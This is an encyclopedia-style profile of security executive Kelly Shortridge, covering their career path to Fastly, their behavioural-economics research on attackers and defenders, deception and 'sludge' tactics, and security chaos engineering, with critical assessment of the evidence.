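# Kelly Shortridge: career, security chaos engineering and comments on AI

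## From investment banking to Chief Product Officer at Fastly

Kelly Shortridge is an American computer-security practitioner and author, and the Chief Product Officer of Fastly, a San Francisco company that delivers and protects web traffic for other businesses. They have a degree in economics and started out in investment banking. Before Fastly they co-founded a startup and held product jobs at a defence contractor and two security companies. They are known mainly for their research applying behavioural economics to attackers and defenders, which they presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, and for the 2023 book *Security Chaos Engineering*, of which they are lead author.

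That work has found an audience among security specialists and the engineers who build and run software. According to *Kelly Shortridge*, Fastly's biography of them, they have spoken at the security conferences Black Hat and RSA Conference, and at KubeCon, a conference for people who run cloud software. They also advise large companies, investors, startups and federal agencies. Their job gives their comments on AI a further basis, because Fastly's staff can directly observe requests to its network from AI crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

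Resilience, a central term in Shortridge's work, is a system's ability to recover from failure and adapt as conditions change. Engineers who aim for it accept that some failures are unavoidable, and they plan how to limit the damage and restore service. In chaos engineering, they test resilience by deliberately causing a fault, such as switching off a server, and observing how the whole system responds. An online shop might keep running without the server, or its owners might discover that the payment page depended on it.

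### Economics and banking

According to an early biography by TROOPERS, a German security conference, Shortridge earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Vassar College in New York State, where they won the Leo M. Prince Prize for Academic Achievement. Their first job was as an analyst at Teneo Capital, an investment bank that advised clients on mergers, acquisitions and raising capital. They covered companies in data security, intelligence and analytics. Analysts are an investment bank's junior staff and spend much of their time valuing companies and preparing documents for buyers and investors, which was useful background for Shortridge's later writing about the return on security spending.

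Fastly now describes Shortridge's banking job as mergers and acquisitions work covering "the cybersecurity and AI sectors". The older TROOPERS biography lists data security, intelligence and analytics instead. Fastly's description may be fair, since many analytics companies used machine learning, but the TROOPERS wording is safer to rely on because it dates from much closer to the job. It gives little reason to think that Shortridge was already an AI specialist as a banker.

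### IperLane and its buyer

After Teneo, Shortridge co-founded IperLane, a mobile monitoring and access control startup, and became its chief operating officer. Products of this kind check the condition of employees' phones and control which company systems each phone can access.

IperLane's buyer was probably CrowdStrike, an American security company. Biographies from Shortridge's time at Capsule8, a later employer, mention a sale without naming the buyer, such as *Kelly Shortridge*, a contributor page on the security news site CyberScoop. In 2023 USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, introduced Shortridge as a startup founder "with an exit to CrowdStrike", and Fastly and several conferences have since used the same phrase. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so these pages amount to Shortridge's own account and don't independently confirm it.

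Neither IperLane nor CrowdStrike appears to have announced a sale. CrowdStrike's *Timeline*, a history on the company's website, includes several acquisitions, from Preempt Security, which made identity-protection software, to the AI security company Pangea, but doesn't mention IperLane. That omission is weak evidence against a sale, because the timeline is a marketing page of highlights and could easily leave out a small early purchase. CrowdStrike was also private until 2019, and private companies can buy small startups without telling the public.

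Shortridge has said for years that IperLane's buyer was CrowdStrike, and Fastly, a publicly traded company, repeats this on its leadership page. CrowdStrike could easily have contradicted the claim. The early biographies might suggest BAE Systems instead, because Shortridge went to work there after IperLane, but TROOPERS named BAE only as Shortridge's employer and did not mention a sale. It is harder to establish what the deal consisted of, because founders use "exit" both for the sale of a whole company and for smaller deals in which the buyer mostly wants the technology or the staff, and neither the price nor the date of this one is public.

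### Product jobs at BAE, SecurityScorecard and Capsule8

Shortridge was product manager for threat analytics at BAE Systems Applied Intelligence, the cyber-security and data-analysis arm of the British defence company, until about mid-2017. Threat analytics software searches records of activity on computers and networks for signs of an attack. A product manager decides what the software should do and which improvements the engineers should build first, which means spending a lot of time with its users.

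They next took a product role at SecurityScorecard, a New York company that grades other organisations' security using evidence visible from outside, such as outdated software on a public website. Businesses use the grades to judge their suppliers. Shortridge worked at BAE before SecurityScorecard, although some later biographies list the two in the opposite order. The TROOPERS biography, which dates from Shortridge's time at BAE, goes from Teneo to IperLane to BAE with no SecurityScorecard in between.

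Shortridge was next vice president of product strategy at Capsule8, which sold protection for Linux, the operating system that most of the world's servers run on. *Kelly Shortridge*, an author page from the technical publisher O'Reilly, gives the title as vice president of product management and strategy. By then Shortridge was a regular conference speaker, with more than 30 conferences in seven countries according to Notist, a site where speakers post their slides.

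The O'Reilly page also shows a change in Shortridge's work. CyberScoop described their research as applying behavioural economics to information security, while O'Reilly's description, also from the Capsule8 years, mentions "behavioral economics and resilience". Resilience, the second of their two main interests, was therefore already part of their public profile before they joined Fastly.

Sophos, a British security company, bought Capsule8 in July 2021. Shortridge seems to have left before the sale or soon after it, since none of their biographies lists a post at Sophos.

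### Fastly

Fastly runs an edge platform, a network of servers close to users that delivers and filters web traffic and runs code for other companies. Suppose a reader in Sydney opens an article from a newspaper whose servers are in the United States. The request goes first to a Fastly server near Sydney. If that server has a copy of the article, it returns it at once. If not, it fetches the article from the newspaper and can keep a copy for the next reader. The server can also block requests that look like attacks. It can run small programs written by the newspaper too, which saves sending the request across the Pacific.

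By Fastly's count, its network served more than 1.8 trillion requests a day in July 2023, and its capacity was 532 terabits per second at the end of 2025. Fastly's customers include Reddit and Universal Music Group.

The date Shortridge joined Fastly is not public, but their titles there show a move from technical adviser to manager. SC Media's *Kelly Shortridge*, an undated page on a security news site, lists them as senior principal product technologist. USENIX listed them as a senior principal engineer in 2023, and Craft Conference's *Kelly Shortridge* still placed them in the Office of the CTO (chief technology officer) in 2024. Software companies give the rank of "principal" to senior people who have influence through their technical judgement and often manage no staff.

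Shortridge's management titles begin in 2024. An older version of Fastly's *Kelly Shortridge* page lists them as senior director of portfolio product management, a job concerned with how a company's products fit together. In October 2024, when the analyst firm RedMonk interviewed them for *Kelly Shortridge Talks Security at Fastly* (2024), they were senior director of the security product line and were also working with Fastly's security research team. By September 2025 they were vice president of security products, according to SICW's *Moderator*, a speaker page for Singapore International Cyber Week.

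Shortridge is now Chief Product Officer at Fastly. Many conference and publisher pages still list an outdated title, either the one from 2023 or a later one.

Fastly does not seem to have announced the appointment. The previous Chief Product Officer, Kip Compton, had joined in January 2024 and left the post in June 2025, when Fastly made him chief executive in place of Todd Nightingale. The company advertised the vacancy from 9 July, in a notice titled *Chief Product Officer* (2025), and eventually filled it from inside. Shortridge was probably promoted between September 2025, when the Singapore page still listed them as a vice president, and 20 April 2026, when Fastly's leadership page had them as Chief Product Officer. The company's results release of 11 February 2026 does not mention the promotion, but its highlights concern financing and product launches, so the omission is weak evidence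 about the date.

The promotion extended Shortridge's responsibilities from security products to Fastly's whole range. In those results Fastly (2026) reported revenue of $624.0 million for 2025, up 15% on the year before. Security products brought in $125.1 million, about a fifth of the total, and grew by 21%. Network services, which speed up websites, apps and media, brought in $477.8 million and grew by 12%. The remaining $21.1 million came mostly from newer products for running customers' code at the edge and for monitoring their traffic. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much Shortridge contributed to the growth in security sales, because they also reflect the sales force and the market.

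They do show a commercial interest relevant to Shortridge's comments on AI. Fastly earns money by filtering unwanted traffic, some of which now comes from AI companies. It also hopes to gain from AI's growth. Compton told investors in the same release that he expected AI to be "an increasing tailwind for our business". A Fastly executive therefore has reasons both to point out the costs that AI imposes on websites and to welcome the technology, so the job could influence their opinions in either direction.

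Shortridge has continued to write technical articles while managing, including several on Fastly's blog about urgent software flaws. One covers React2Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in 2025 in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw allowed attackers to run their own code on a victim's server. Fastly offered customers a "virtual patch", a rule on its own servers that blocks requests exploiting the flaw before they reach the vulnerable website. Customers still have to repair the software itself, but the patch gives them more time to do it. Shortridge followed up with an article on which industries and regions attackers were targeting, and in 2026 wrote about a similar pair of flaws in PHP, one of the most common programming languages on the web.

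Other articles are closer to the book. One guides beginners through a small chaos experiment that checks basic security assumptions about a website, and another explains deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. A third argues that defenders should move beyond regular expressions, the text-matching patterns that many security filters use to recognise attacks.

### The ACM Queue board and other work

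Shortridge sits on the editorial board of *ACM Queue*, a magazine for working software engineers published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. In 2023 USENIX's *Kelly Shortridge, Fastly, Inc* called it the "Review Board"; Fastly and the RSA Conference now use "editorial board". Shortridge has also published papers through the ACM and two other professional bodies, the IEEE and USENIX, on behavioural science in security, deceiving attackers, and whether spending on resilience pays for itself.

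They also hold a patent on software for resilience stress testing at scale, according to RSA Conference's *Kelly Shortridge*. Shortridge prefers the term "resilience stress test" to "chaos experiment" and uses it in the title of their beginners' article for Fastly.

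## Behavioural economics applied to attackers and defenders

Shortridge became known as a speaker through two talks in 2017, near the end of their time at BAE. They gave *Volatile Memory* at TROOPERS on 23 March and *Big Game Theory Hunting* at Black Hat USA on 26 July. Both talks drew on behavioural economics, the study of how people's actual choices differ from those of a perfectly rational person. Shortridge argued that defenders should expect both attackers and themselves to have limited memories, learn by trial and error and make predictable mistakes.

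### The case against traditional game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The Black Hat slides illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma. If two suspects both refuse to confess, each loses 1 point, and if both confess, each loses 2. If only one confesses, that suspect loses nothing and the other loses 4. Each suspect loses less by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although each would lose less if both refused.

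Researchers often model security as a "defender-attacker-defender" game. The defender invests in protection, the attacker studies it and chooses an attack, and the defender responds. According to the slides, these models assume that players are indifferent to risk and that attackers want to do as much harm as possible. Many criminals are more interested in making money. Shortridge described security as a continuous contest in which each side knows things the other doesn't and one side's loss need not equal the other's gain.

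Shortridge's claim in the slides that traditional game theory cannot account for most of these features goes too far. Game theorists have modelled sequential games and hidden information for decades, and the slides include both in their introduction to the subject. Shortridge's objection to the assumption that players are rational is much stronger. To find an equilibrium, a player may have to reason about an opponent who is also reasoning about them, and in experiments people often don't play the equilibrium. A defender who assumes a perfectly rational opponent could spend money blocking moves that real attackers would never think of.

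The equilibrium strategy is still useful because it guarantees a minimum result against any opponent in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A defender who tries to exploit an attacker's habits can do better than that minimum, but can also do worse if they have misjudged the attacker.

### Thinking, learning and a formula for attackers

Behavioural game theory starts from experiments on how people play. The slides divide what players do into "thinking" and "learning". Thinking means working out how an opponent is likely to respond. Working memory limits this, so most people struggle to plan beyond the next round. Learning means predicting an opponent's moves from earlier rounds.

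In her summary of the TROOPERS talk, Shortridge mentions one model of learning, self-tuning EWA (experience-weighted attraction). It scores each available move based on what the move earned when the player chose it and what it would have earned when the player chose something else. The model uses the player's own history to calculate how much weight to give older rounds.

At Black Hat Shortridge used a simpler rule, in which an attacker revises the value U of an action after each attempt:

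change in U = α × (R − U)

R is the result (1 for a success, −1 for a failure), and α is the learning rate, which sets how strongly a new result changes the attacker's opinion. Suppose an attacker with a learning rate of 0.2 tries stolen passwords for the first time, so U starts at 0. One success raises U to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. A failure then cuts it to about 0.09, which is still positive. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same three results would take U to 0.5, 0.75 and −0.125, and the attacker would be much more willing to try something else.

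The slides wrongly describe the first step as making the attacker 20% more likely to repeat the action; the formula gives a value, not a probability. To predict behaviour, a defender also needs the values of the attacker's other options, because under a rule given later in the slides, the attacker takes the action with the highest U. In practice, defenders can score only the attempts they detect, so their records will overrepresent failures, and they may underestimate how much an attacker likes a method that has been working unnoticed.

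The talk's main numerical evidence comes from *Know Your Enemy* (2016), in which Veksler and Buchler simulated 200 consecutive security games against attackers with different learning rates. A defender who never changed strategy prevented 10% to 25% of attacks. The game-theory strategy prevented 50%, and choosing at random prevented 49.6%. A defender who modelled the attacker's learning prevented 61% to 77%. Shortridge concluded that even random variation is better than a fixed defence. The advantage of modelling would probably be smaller against real people, because simulated attackers learn by rules that a model can capture fairly well.

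### How a bias changes a defender's choice

Shortridge attributed several biases to defenders and explained the main one in O'Reilly's *Kelly Shortridge on overcoming common missteps affecting security decision-making*. According to prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and take bigger risks when they are behind. A gambler who has lost money may make a long-shot bet to win it back. Shortridge thought many defenders were in the same position, especially just after a breach. They bought specialised tools against attacks with a 1% likelihood and neglected basics such as two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

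An example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. A company can afford either two-factor authentication or a specialised tool at the same price. Each year there is a 30% chance that someone will break in with a stolen password and cause $1 million of damage, and a 1% chance of an attack that would cause $5 million of damage and that only the specialised tool would stop. With neither product, the expected annual loss is $300,000 from stolen passwords plus $50,000 from the other attack.

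Two-factor authentication would cut the risk from stolen passwords to 3%, which seems to leave an expected loss of $80,000. At this point Shortridge recommended "belief prompting", or asking how the opponent will respond to a move before making it. Attackers might set up fake login pages that collect the second code as well as the password. If that raises the risk to 10%, the expected loss is $150,000, which is still half of what would remain with the specialised tool.

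Now suppose the company has just suffered the rare attack, and the person in charge feels that the chance of another is 10%.

| Purchase | Actual expected loss | Loss as the biased defender sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $350,000 | $800,000 |
| Two-factor authentication | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Specialised tool | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The defender buys the tool, and the company's expected loss is twice what it could have been. A smaller error could have had the same result, since any estimate above 4% would lead the defender to buy the tool.

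Shortridge's remedy was the decision tree, a diagram of the attacker's possible routes with the defences on each and a rough probability for every branch. In this case the 10% would be written down where a colleague could question it, and after an incident the team could see which assumption had failed. When a company hired testers to break into its systems, Shortridge also wanted it to ask them for a tree showing which paths they took or rejected, and why. The method's weakness is that the probabilities are often guesses, and drawing a tree does not make them more accurate.

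Some evidence suggests that framing affects professional defenders. In *Effects of Gain/Loss Framing in Cyber Defense Decision-Making*, Nathan Bos and colleagues gave 17 experienced professionals realistic scenarios. Those who started with a network already in quarantine used the quarantine system more than those who started without one. The difference was significant in only one of the two main problems, and the study did not examine what defenders buy, so Shortridge's account of niche tools is plausible but unproven. Defenders may neglect the basics for more ordinary reasons, such as employees' complaints about extra login steps.

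### Wasting an attacker's time

Shortridge advised defenders to interfere with attackers' learning. Attackers have to explore a network that its owners already know. Attackers also have time to prepare, and Shortridge wanted to turn this strength against them with strategies that "lead them down rabbit holes", as quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber-risk analysis, time are keys to infosec says game theory* (2017).

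One suggestion was to invent a company rule called the "Avallach policy". When a suspicious email arrives, the company replies that the email violates the policy. The company also places a document about the policy on its network and records who opens the file. Employees have no reason to look for it, so anyone who opens it is probably an intruder who has spent time researching a rule that doesn't exist.

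The slides cite Emmanuel Macron's 2017 French presidential campaign as a real case. Its staff allegedly logged in to attackers' fake websites with bogus names and passwords, which the attackers would then have had to sort from the real ones. It is unclear how well this worked. The attackers still obtained and published gigabytes of the campaign's data, and no official analysis of the deception has appeared.

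Analysts study malicious software (malware) on isolated test computers, and some malware stays inactive if it detects signs of one. Another tactic Shortridge proposed was to put such signs on ordinary computers, for example files with the names of analysis tools, and change them at every start-up. Malware might then stay inactive on a real target. Although Shortridge presented this as a way to exploit learning, it acts first on a program, so it would work even if the attacker had no biases.

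Shortridge developed the idea with the software engineer Ryan Petrich in *Lamboozling Attackers* (2021), an article for *ACM Queue*. They criticised the traditional honeypot, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable, because experienced attackers may notice that it has no connection to anything else. Shortridge and Petrich proposed "deception environments", isolated copies of complete working systems in which software engineers could mislead intruders and watch what they do. They did not test this design in an experiment.

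Companies have begun to use parts of it. According to SC Media's *Defense through misdirection*, a large airline that uses Fastly built a fake version of one of its web applications, with false data and deliberate flaws, to study the people who attacked it. Fastly doesn't sell full deception environments, but *Make Attackers Cry* (Bellon, 2025) announced a simpler "Deception" action for the company's web firewall. When someone tries a stolen password, the firewall can replace it with nonsense before passing on the request. The website then correctly rejects the login, and the attacker discards a working password. These accounts come from Fastly's marketing staff and include no measurements of how often attackers are fooled.

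### Sludge

In a paper released in November 2022, Shortridge and three co-authors connected the idea of wasting time to a wider theory of friction. The first author was Josiah Dykstra, then a technical fellow at the US National Security Agency (NSA), whom USENIX describes as a computer scientist and former cyber operator. The others were Jamie Met of the NSA and Douglas Hough of the public health school at Johns Hopkins University. They published a revised version at a conference in Hawaii in 2025, by which time Dykstra had moved to the security company Trail of Bits.

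The term "sludge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who are better known for the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that makes the better option easier to take. Sludge is friction that makes a good outcome harder to reach, such as the many steps needed to cancel a subscription. In *Sludge for Good* (2022), Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues proposed imposing sludge on attackers, who would lose money or time, give up information or become frustrated.

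They ranked techniques from light to heavy. A warning banner on a login page is light, and attackers can ignore it. Heavier methods include slowing a suspect's connection or planting an attractive file that takes enormous time and disk space to open. Defenders can also use servers that exist for only seconds or minutes, so that an intruder keeps losing access. Government sanctions are at the heavy end. They fit awkwardly, because the revised paper says that retaliation is not sludge, and sanctions against a country's hackers look a lot like retaliation.

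The paper reports no experiments of its own. In one laboratory test it cites, decoys with slow connections increased an attack's average run time from 243 to 688 seconds. In another study, deception against malware increased the defender's own computing use by 13% to 15%, and the researchers did not measure the burden on the attacker. The authors also interpret public events as sludge. For instance, they credit it with slowing ransomware in early 2022 because an NSA official partly attributed a decline to sanctions on Russia. That is one official's opinion, and Russia also invaded Ukraine in that period, so the decline could have had other causes.

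Dykstra and colleagues acknowledged the lack of evaluation and warned that sludge won't stop a determined attacker with enough resources. They suggested testing it by finding two networks under attack from the same group, using sludge on one, and comparing them. Dykstra told TechTarget that results would depend on the attacker and the circumstances, and probably not on the number of obstacles.

Shortridge and Dykstra (2023) also addressed the defender's side of this problem in *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances in Optimizing Cybersecurity*, arguing that organisations should count what they give up when they choose one security measure over another. The specialised tool in the earlier example has such a cost because the company could have bought two-factor authentication for the same money.

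### Do professional attackers have these biases?

Most research on cognitive bias used students or members of the public, and professional attackers may be different. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, reviewed experiments with professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks as a test. On average, the red teamers were more rational and less spontaneous than the general population, and enjoyed difficult problems more. These findings support the objection that attackers may differ, at least as a warning against applying figures from ordinary laboratory studies to them.

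In the Tularosa Study, which had more than 130 participants, everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm on one before breaking into a real machine. Successful uses of the most popular attack tool fell by 65%. In an earlier exercise, Ferguson-Walter's team told three experts that a network contained decoys when it had none. The experts spent a long time looking for decoys and confidently identified real machines as fake.

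The role of biases in these results is less certain. In the decoy condition, the Tularosa network had 50 real machines and 50 decoys, and participants aimed 52% of their commands at decoys. A rational attacker who couldn't tell them apart would have aimed about the same share at decoys. The study is good evidence that false information slows experts down, which is most of what Shortridge's tactics require, but it doesn't show that the tactics work by exploiting irrationality.

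In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026), Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues tested 33 skilled attackers for base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how rare something is when a striking detail suggests it. They put very old, vulnerable software on a server that was otherwise up to date, a combination that should have made attackers suspicious. Each participant attacked one network where that server held only irrelevant files and another where it also held about 20 files resembling the target. Participants performed significantly worse when the fake targets were present. This is closer to what Shortridge proposed, but only the fake files differed between the two conditions, so some of the effect could be ordinary deception rather than base-rate neglect.

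The US intelligence research agency IARPA has funded more work of this kind through a programme called ReSCIND, though *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) still calls the study of attackers' biases a young field. A related project, GAMBiT, used human red teams and planted triggers for particular biases. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a well-protected file of little value, meant to trigger the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting because of effort already spent. In the project's later design, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), the defender's software slightly raises its estimate of an attacker's bias after each revealing action. In 2017, Shortridge had suggested tracking attackers with a similar update rule. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since both borrowed from older research on reinforcement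 learning.

The participants in all these experiments had permission to attack, so they faced no risk of arrest. Tularosa's participants also faced no live defenders and had only two days to work. Ferguson-Walter accepts that the results may not apply to criminals or to hackers from other countries, and doubts that anyone could run a controlled experiment on real attackers.

Automated attacks are a more serious problem for the theory, because a simple script doesn't get frustrated or persist with a failing attack because of the effort already put in. Several of the tactics would still work on a script. A limit on login attempts slows both programs and people, and a false "invalid password" message can end up in a script's results. The Avallach policy needs a curious reader, which until recently meant a human, but attacks run by AI make it less certain that the reader has to be one.

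## Security chaos engineering: the method and its evidence

Shortridge's early work aimed to predict or trick attackers, which is of limited use to a company whose own safeguards don't work as it believes. Security chaos engineering tests whether they do. It is a form of chaos engineering in which the introduced fault imitates an attack, a misconfiguration or a failed safeguard. Others invented the method, and Shortridge expanded it from a testing technique into a general approach to designing software, spending security budgets and investigating incidents.

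### From Netflix to UnitedHealth Group

Chaos engineering started at Netflix. In 2011 the company described Chaos Monkey, a tool that switched off live servers to test whether Netflix's services would keep working, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025), a study of the method's use on GitHub.

Aaron Rinehart applied the idea to security while he was chief security architect at UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. In *Security Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, he traces the work to a problem with design reviews. His team had to recommend protections from incomplete technical documents and was never sure how accurate the results were. In 2018 the group had more than 380 business entities and 270,000 employees, so nobody could have checked every system by hand.

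The team responded with ChaoSlingr, an open-source program from 2017 that introduced security faults into systems on Amazon's cloud. Slides from Verica, a chaos engineering startup that Rinehart later co-founded, list an opt-in and opt-out system among ChaoSlingr's features. In Snyk's interview *Security Chaos Engineering*, Rinehart called himself the first person to apply Netflix's method to security. His claim is hard to check because companies rarely publish how they test their defences.

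### The 2019 talk, the report and the book

Shortridge approached the subject through DevOps, the practice of making the same teams responsible for building and running software. Shortridge spoke about it at Black Hat on 7 August 2019 with Nicole Forsgren, a Google Cloud researcher who had led the largest surveys of DevOps. In *Controlled Chaos*, Shortridge and Forsgren (2019) told security teams to expect their safeguards to fail and to practise responding to incidents instead of trying to avoid them all.

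The speakers wanted these teams to measure time to recovery and pay less attention to the time between failures. Suppose one online shop fails once a year for 24 hours, and another fails 12 times a year for five minutes each. The first shop goes longer between failures, but its customers lose a full day of service a year, compared with an hour at the second.

Time to recovery is a poorer measure for data theft. A hospital can restore its website in an hour, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. It also has to limit how much an intruder can reach and for how long, which was the purpose of the "D.I.E." model in the talk. D.I.E. stands for distributed (several systems share the work), immutable (nobody changes a server after it starts) and ephemeral (each server exists only briefly). Shortridge and Dykstra later included the use of ephemeral servers in their work on sludge.

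Shortridge and Forsgren suggested a rule that crashes a server whenever anything writes to its disk. This would stop an intruder from saving files there, but an intruder who could trigger the rule repeatedly might take the service down. They also proposed tests such as changing the secret tokens that programs use to identify themselves, to see whether any service still accepted the old ones. Another test was to copy terabytes of data out of the company and see whether anyone noticed the jump in the cloud bill.

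*Security Chaos Engineering* (Rinehart and Shortridge, 2020), a 90-page O'Reilly report published in December, was the first short guide to the method. It listed Rinehart first and included cases from the bank Capital One and the medical supplier Cardinal Health. The full book, also called *Security Chaos Engineering*, came out in March 2023 with Shortridge's name first. In an interview with the software security company ReversingLabs, Shortridge described writing 140,000 words over nine months and credited Rinehart with chapter nine, the case studies. The book has six case studies, from Capital One, Cardinal Health, UnitedHealth, Verizon, OpenDoor and Accenture.

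### An experiment step by step

The first step is to name the system's critical functions, the things it exists to do. For a health insurer, one might be paying claims. In *The Basics of Software Resilience and Security Chaos Engineering*, Shortridge recommends mapping how information flows to these functions and writing down the point at which each would fail. A team should begin experiments only after doing this.

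Next, the team states an assumption in the form "if X happens, we are confident that the system will do Y". UnitedHealth's most famous experiment concerned ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts network connections. Opening the wrong one can expose a private database to the internet. The team assumed that if someone misconfigured a port, by accident or on purpose, the company would immediately detect the change, block it and alert its security staff.

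The team then writes a plan for where and when to run the experiment and what evidence to collect, and tells the people the experiment could affect. Next, it introduces the fault, in this case by misconfiguring a port. It watches the firewall, which is supposed to block forbidden connections, along with the other tools, the logs and the staff who should receive an alert.

In the *Screaming in the Cloud* podcast episode *Creating A Resilient Security Strategy Through Chaos Engineering with Kelly Shortridge*, Shortridge said that the firewall detected the misconfigured port only 60% of the time, but that a common cloud tool used mainly to track configuration settings caught the change and alerted responders.

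The team could conclude that its assumption about the firewall was wrong and that a tool it had not counted on was doing part of the firewall's job. The engineers would have overestimated the company's exposure if they had watched only the firewall, and they would have missed the firewall's failures if they had checked only whether an alert arrived.

The engineers could not conclude that the firewall would catch 60% of such changes in future. The precision of that estimate depends partly on the number of trials, which Shortridge did not give. If the firewall caught 6 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If it caught 60 out of 100, the range would be 50% to 70%. To learn why the firewall missed the other changes, the engineers would have to compare the cases and see, for example, whether its settings differed between parts of the company. The result also covers only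 one kind of mistake, so it doesn't show how well the firewall would stop an attacker who notices the defences and tries something else.

Shortridge's account does not give a success rate for the configuration tool either. Suppose the tool caught 90% of changes. If its misses were independent of the firewall's, both would fail together 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1). But if the tool missed only changes that the firewall also missed, perhaps because neither covered some forgotten account, they would fail together 10% of the time. Testing each product separately can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

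The last steps are to change the design and repeat the experiment. A team could correct the firewall's settings, or have the configuration tool close the port automatically as well as send an alert. It would then misconfigure the port again to check the fix, and repeat the test on a schedule because a later update could undo the fix.

### Design before training

No company can run every experiment or fix everything it finds. Shortridge's "effort investment portfolio" is the idea that a team should divide its limited effort deliberately, as an investor divides money. On Screaming in the Cloud, they said that the part of a typical business application that processes payments deserves a lot of security effort, while the part that produces reports usually doesn't.

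Shortridge ranks possible fixes in an "ice cream cone", with the most effective at the wide top and the least effective at the tip. It closely resembles the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety, where removing a dangerous machine is better than putting up a warning sign. Here it is with illustrative examples for stolen passwords:

| Level, from best to worst | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | Replace passwords with a login method that has no password to steal |
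| Substitute something less hazardous | Give staff one well-protected login instead of twenty passwords |
| Add safety devices and guards | Limit which systems each account can reach |
| Add warnings | Alert staff to a login from an unusual country |
| Rely on rules and training | Teach employees to recognise fake login pages |

The ranking is based on the idea that a fix is less reliable the more it depends on people behaving perfectly. Training comes last because an employee may open thousands of harmless links in a month, and one mistake can let an attacker in. Shortridge also argues that repeated experiments prepare incident responders for real attacks, much as fire drills prepare people for fires. This is compatible with ranking training last, because security is the responders' specialty and main job, which it isn't for most employees.

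Shortridge also rejects the search for a single "root cause" after an incident. In the Dark Reading interview *Welcome to the Resilience Revolution, Where Defenders Act More Like Attackers*, they gave the example of a salesperson who clicks a malicious link while trying to close a deal. Rather than stop at "human error", Shortridge would also examine the pressure to close the deal and whether the system's design was confusing. A list of contributing factors can become too long to act on, though, so the team still has to decide which to fix first.

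Shortridge presented the same ideas in a 2023 Black Hat talk, "Fast, Ever-Evolving Defenders: The Resilience Revolution", and urged defenders to copy attackers' speed and their habit of testing what works. One of their main recommendations was infrastructure as code, in which engineers describe servers and settings in files and software sets them up automatically. Shortridge said this can deliver security fixes within hours and makes changes easy to reverse (Cybersecurity Dive, 2023). It can spread a mistake just as quickly, so it works best with tests before each release.

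Shortridge also told Dark Reading that threat hunting, in which specialists search a network for hidden intruders, is not very useful for building resilience. They preferred design measures such as isolation, which limit many kinds of attack. This is sound advice on where to start, but isolation won't remove an intruder who is already inside.

### A small experiment on a website

Shortridge's example for beginners is much smaller than UnitedHealth's. In *Chaotic Good*, an article on Fastly's blog, they test two assumptions about a website. One is that its private pages require a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies a visitor's browser. The other is that the site rejects requests from pages on other websites.

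When a visitor requests a page, a program on Fastly's servers makes two copies of the request. It removes the cookie from one and changes the other so it seems to come from a different website. It then compares the response to each copy with the response to the original. If the page is the same without the cookie, the site apparently doesn't require one.

The example is easy to follow, but its results can be wrong. Many login pages contain a random code that changes on every visit, so two responses would differ regardless of the cookie, and the program would wrongly report that the page required one. A team could guard against this by first sending the unmodified request twice to see how much the page varies on its own. The second test can raise a false alarm because sites often send the same page to everyone and rely on the visitor's browser to keep it from other websites. The browser decides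 by reading headers that the program doesn't compare.

Shortridge presents this design as a way to experiment without disrupting visitors. The published code could still slow a site because it waits for the extra responses before sending the visitor the page. A busy site would do better to send the page first, or to test only a small share of requests.

Shortridge's patent on stress testing at scale may cover a more ambitious method, but their RSA Conference biography does not explain how it works or whether Fastly uses it.

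### Does it pay?

*From Lemons to Peaches* (Shortridge, 2023), a two-page paper for the IEEE's 2022 Secure Development Conference, makes the financial case for security chaos engineering. Its title comes from economists' slang for bad and good purchases. Shortridge argues that traditional security spending pays off only when it prevents an attack, and that attacks are inevitable. Security chaos engineering can bring other returns by limiting the damage, speeding up recovery, revealing products that don't work and reducing the delays that security rules impose on other staff.

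Shortridge suggests that a company should count it as a victory if its revenue doubles while its losses from attacks stay the same. For instance, $1 million of losses would fall from 2% of revenue to 1% if revenue grew from $50 million to $100 million. The ratio is easy to calculate but is weak evidence of the method's contribution, because revenue can double for unrelated reasons and a company can avoid costly attacks by luck in a given year.

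The paper contains no new data. Its strongest figure comes from Cisco's *Security Outcomes Study 2*, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 5,123 IT, security and privacy professionals in 27 countries in mid-2021. Organisations that had made chaos engineering standard practice were twice as likely to achieve high resilience. The finding concerns chaos engineering in general and is only a correlation. Companies with skilled engineers and large budgets are probably more likely both to run such experiments and to recover well. In the same survey, organisations that regularly tested their disaster recovery in several ways were 2.5 times more likely to keep their business running, so more ordinary tests may help just as much.

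### Case studies and independent research

Most of the evidence for security chaos engineering comes from companies that use it. The UnitedHealth result is valuable because a team tested a specific belief and found it was wrong. Other accounts are less specific. In a 2021 talk for Conf42, an online engineering conference, a practitioner from Capital One said that constant testing removes guesswork, helps train new staff and makes audits easier, but the talk's published summary includes no before-and-after measurements.

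The book's cases are also a favourable sample. Rinehart introduces them as stories from organisations that have "successfully implemented" the method, so they can't show how often it fails. He also had a commercial interest as co-founder of a company in the field. Shortridge's blog article likewise recommends running experiments on a Fastly product.

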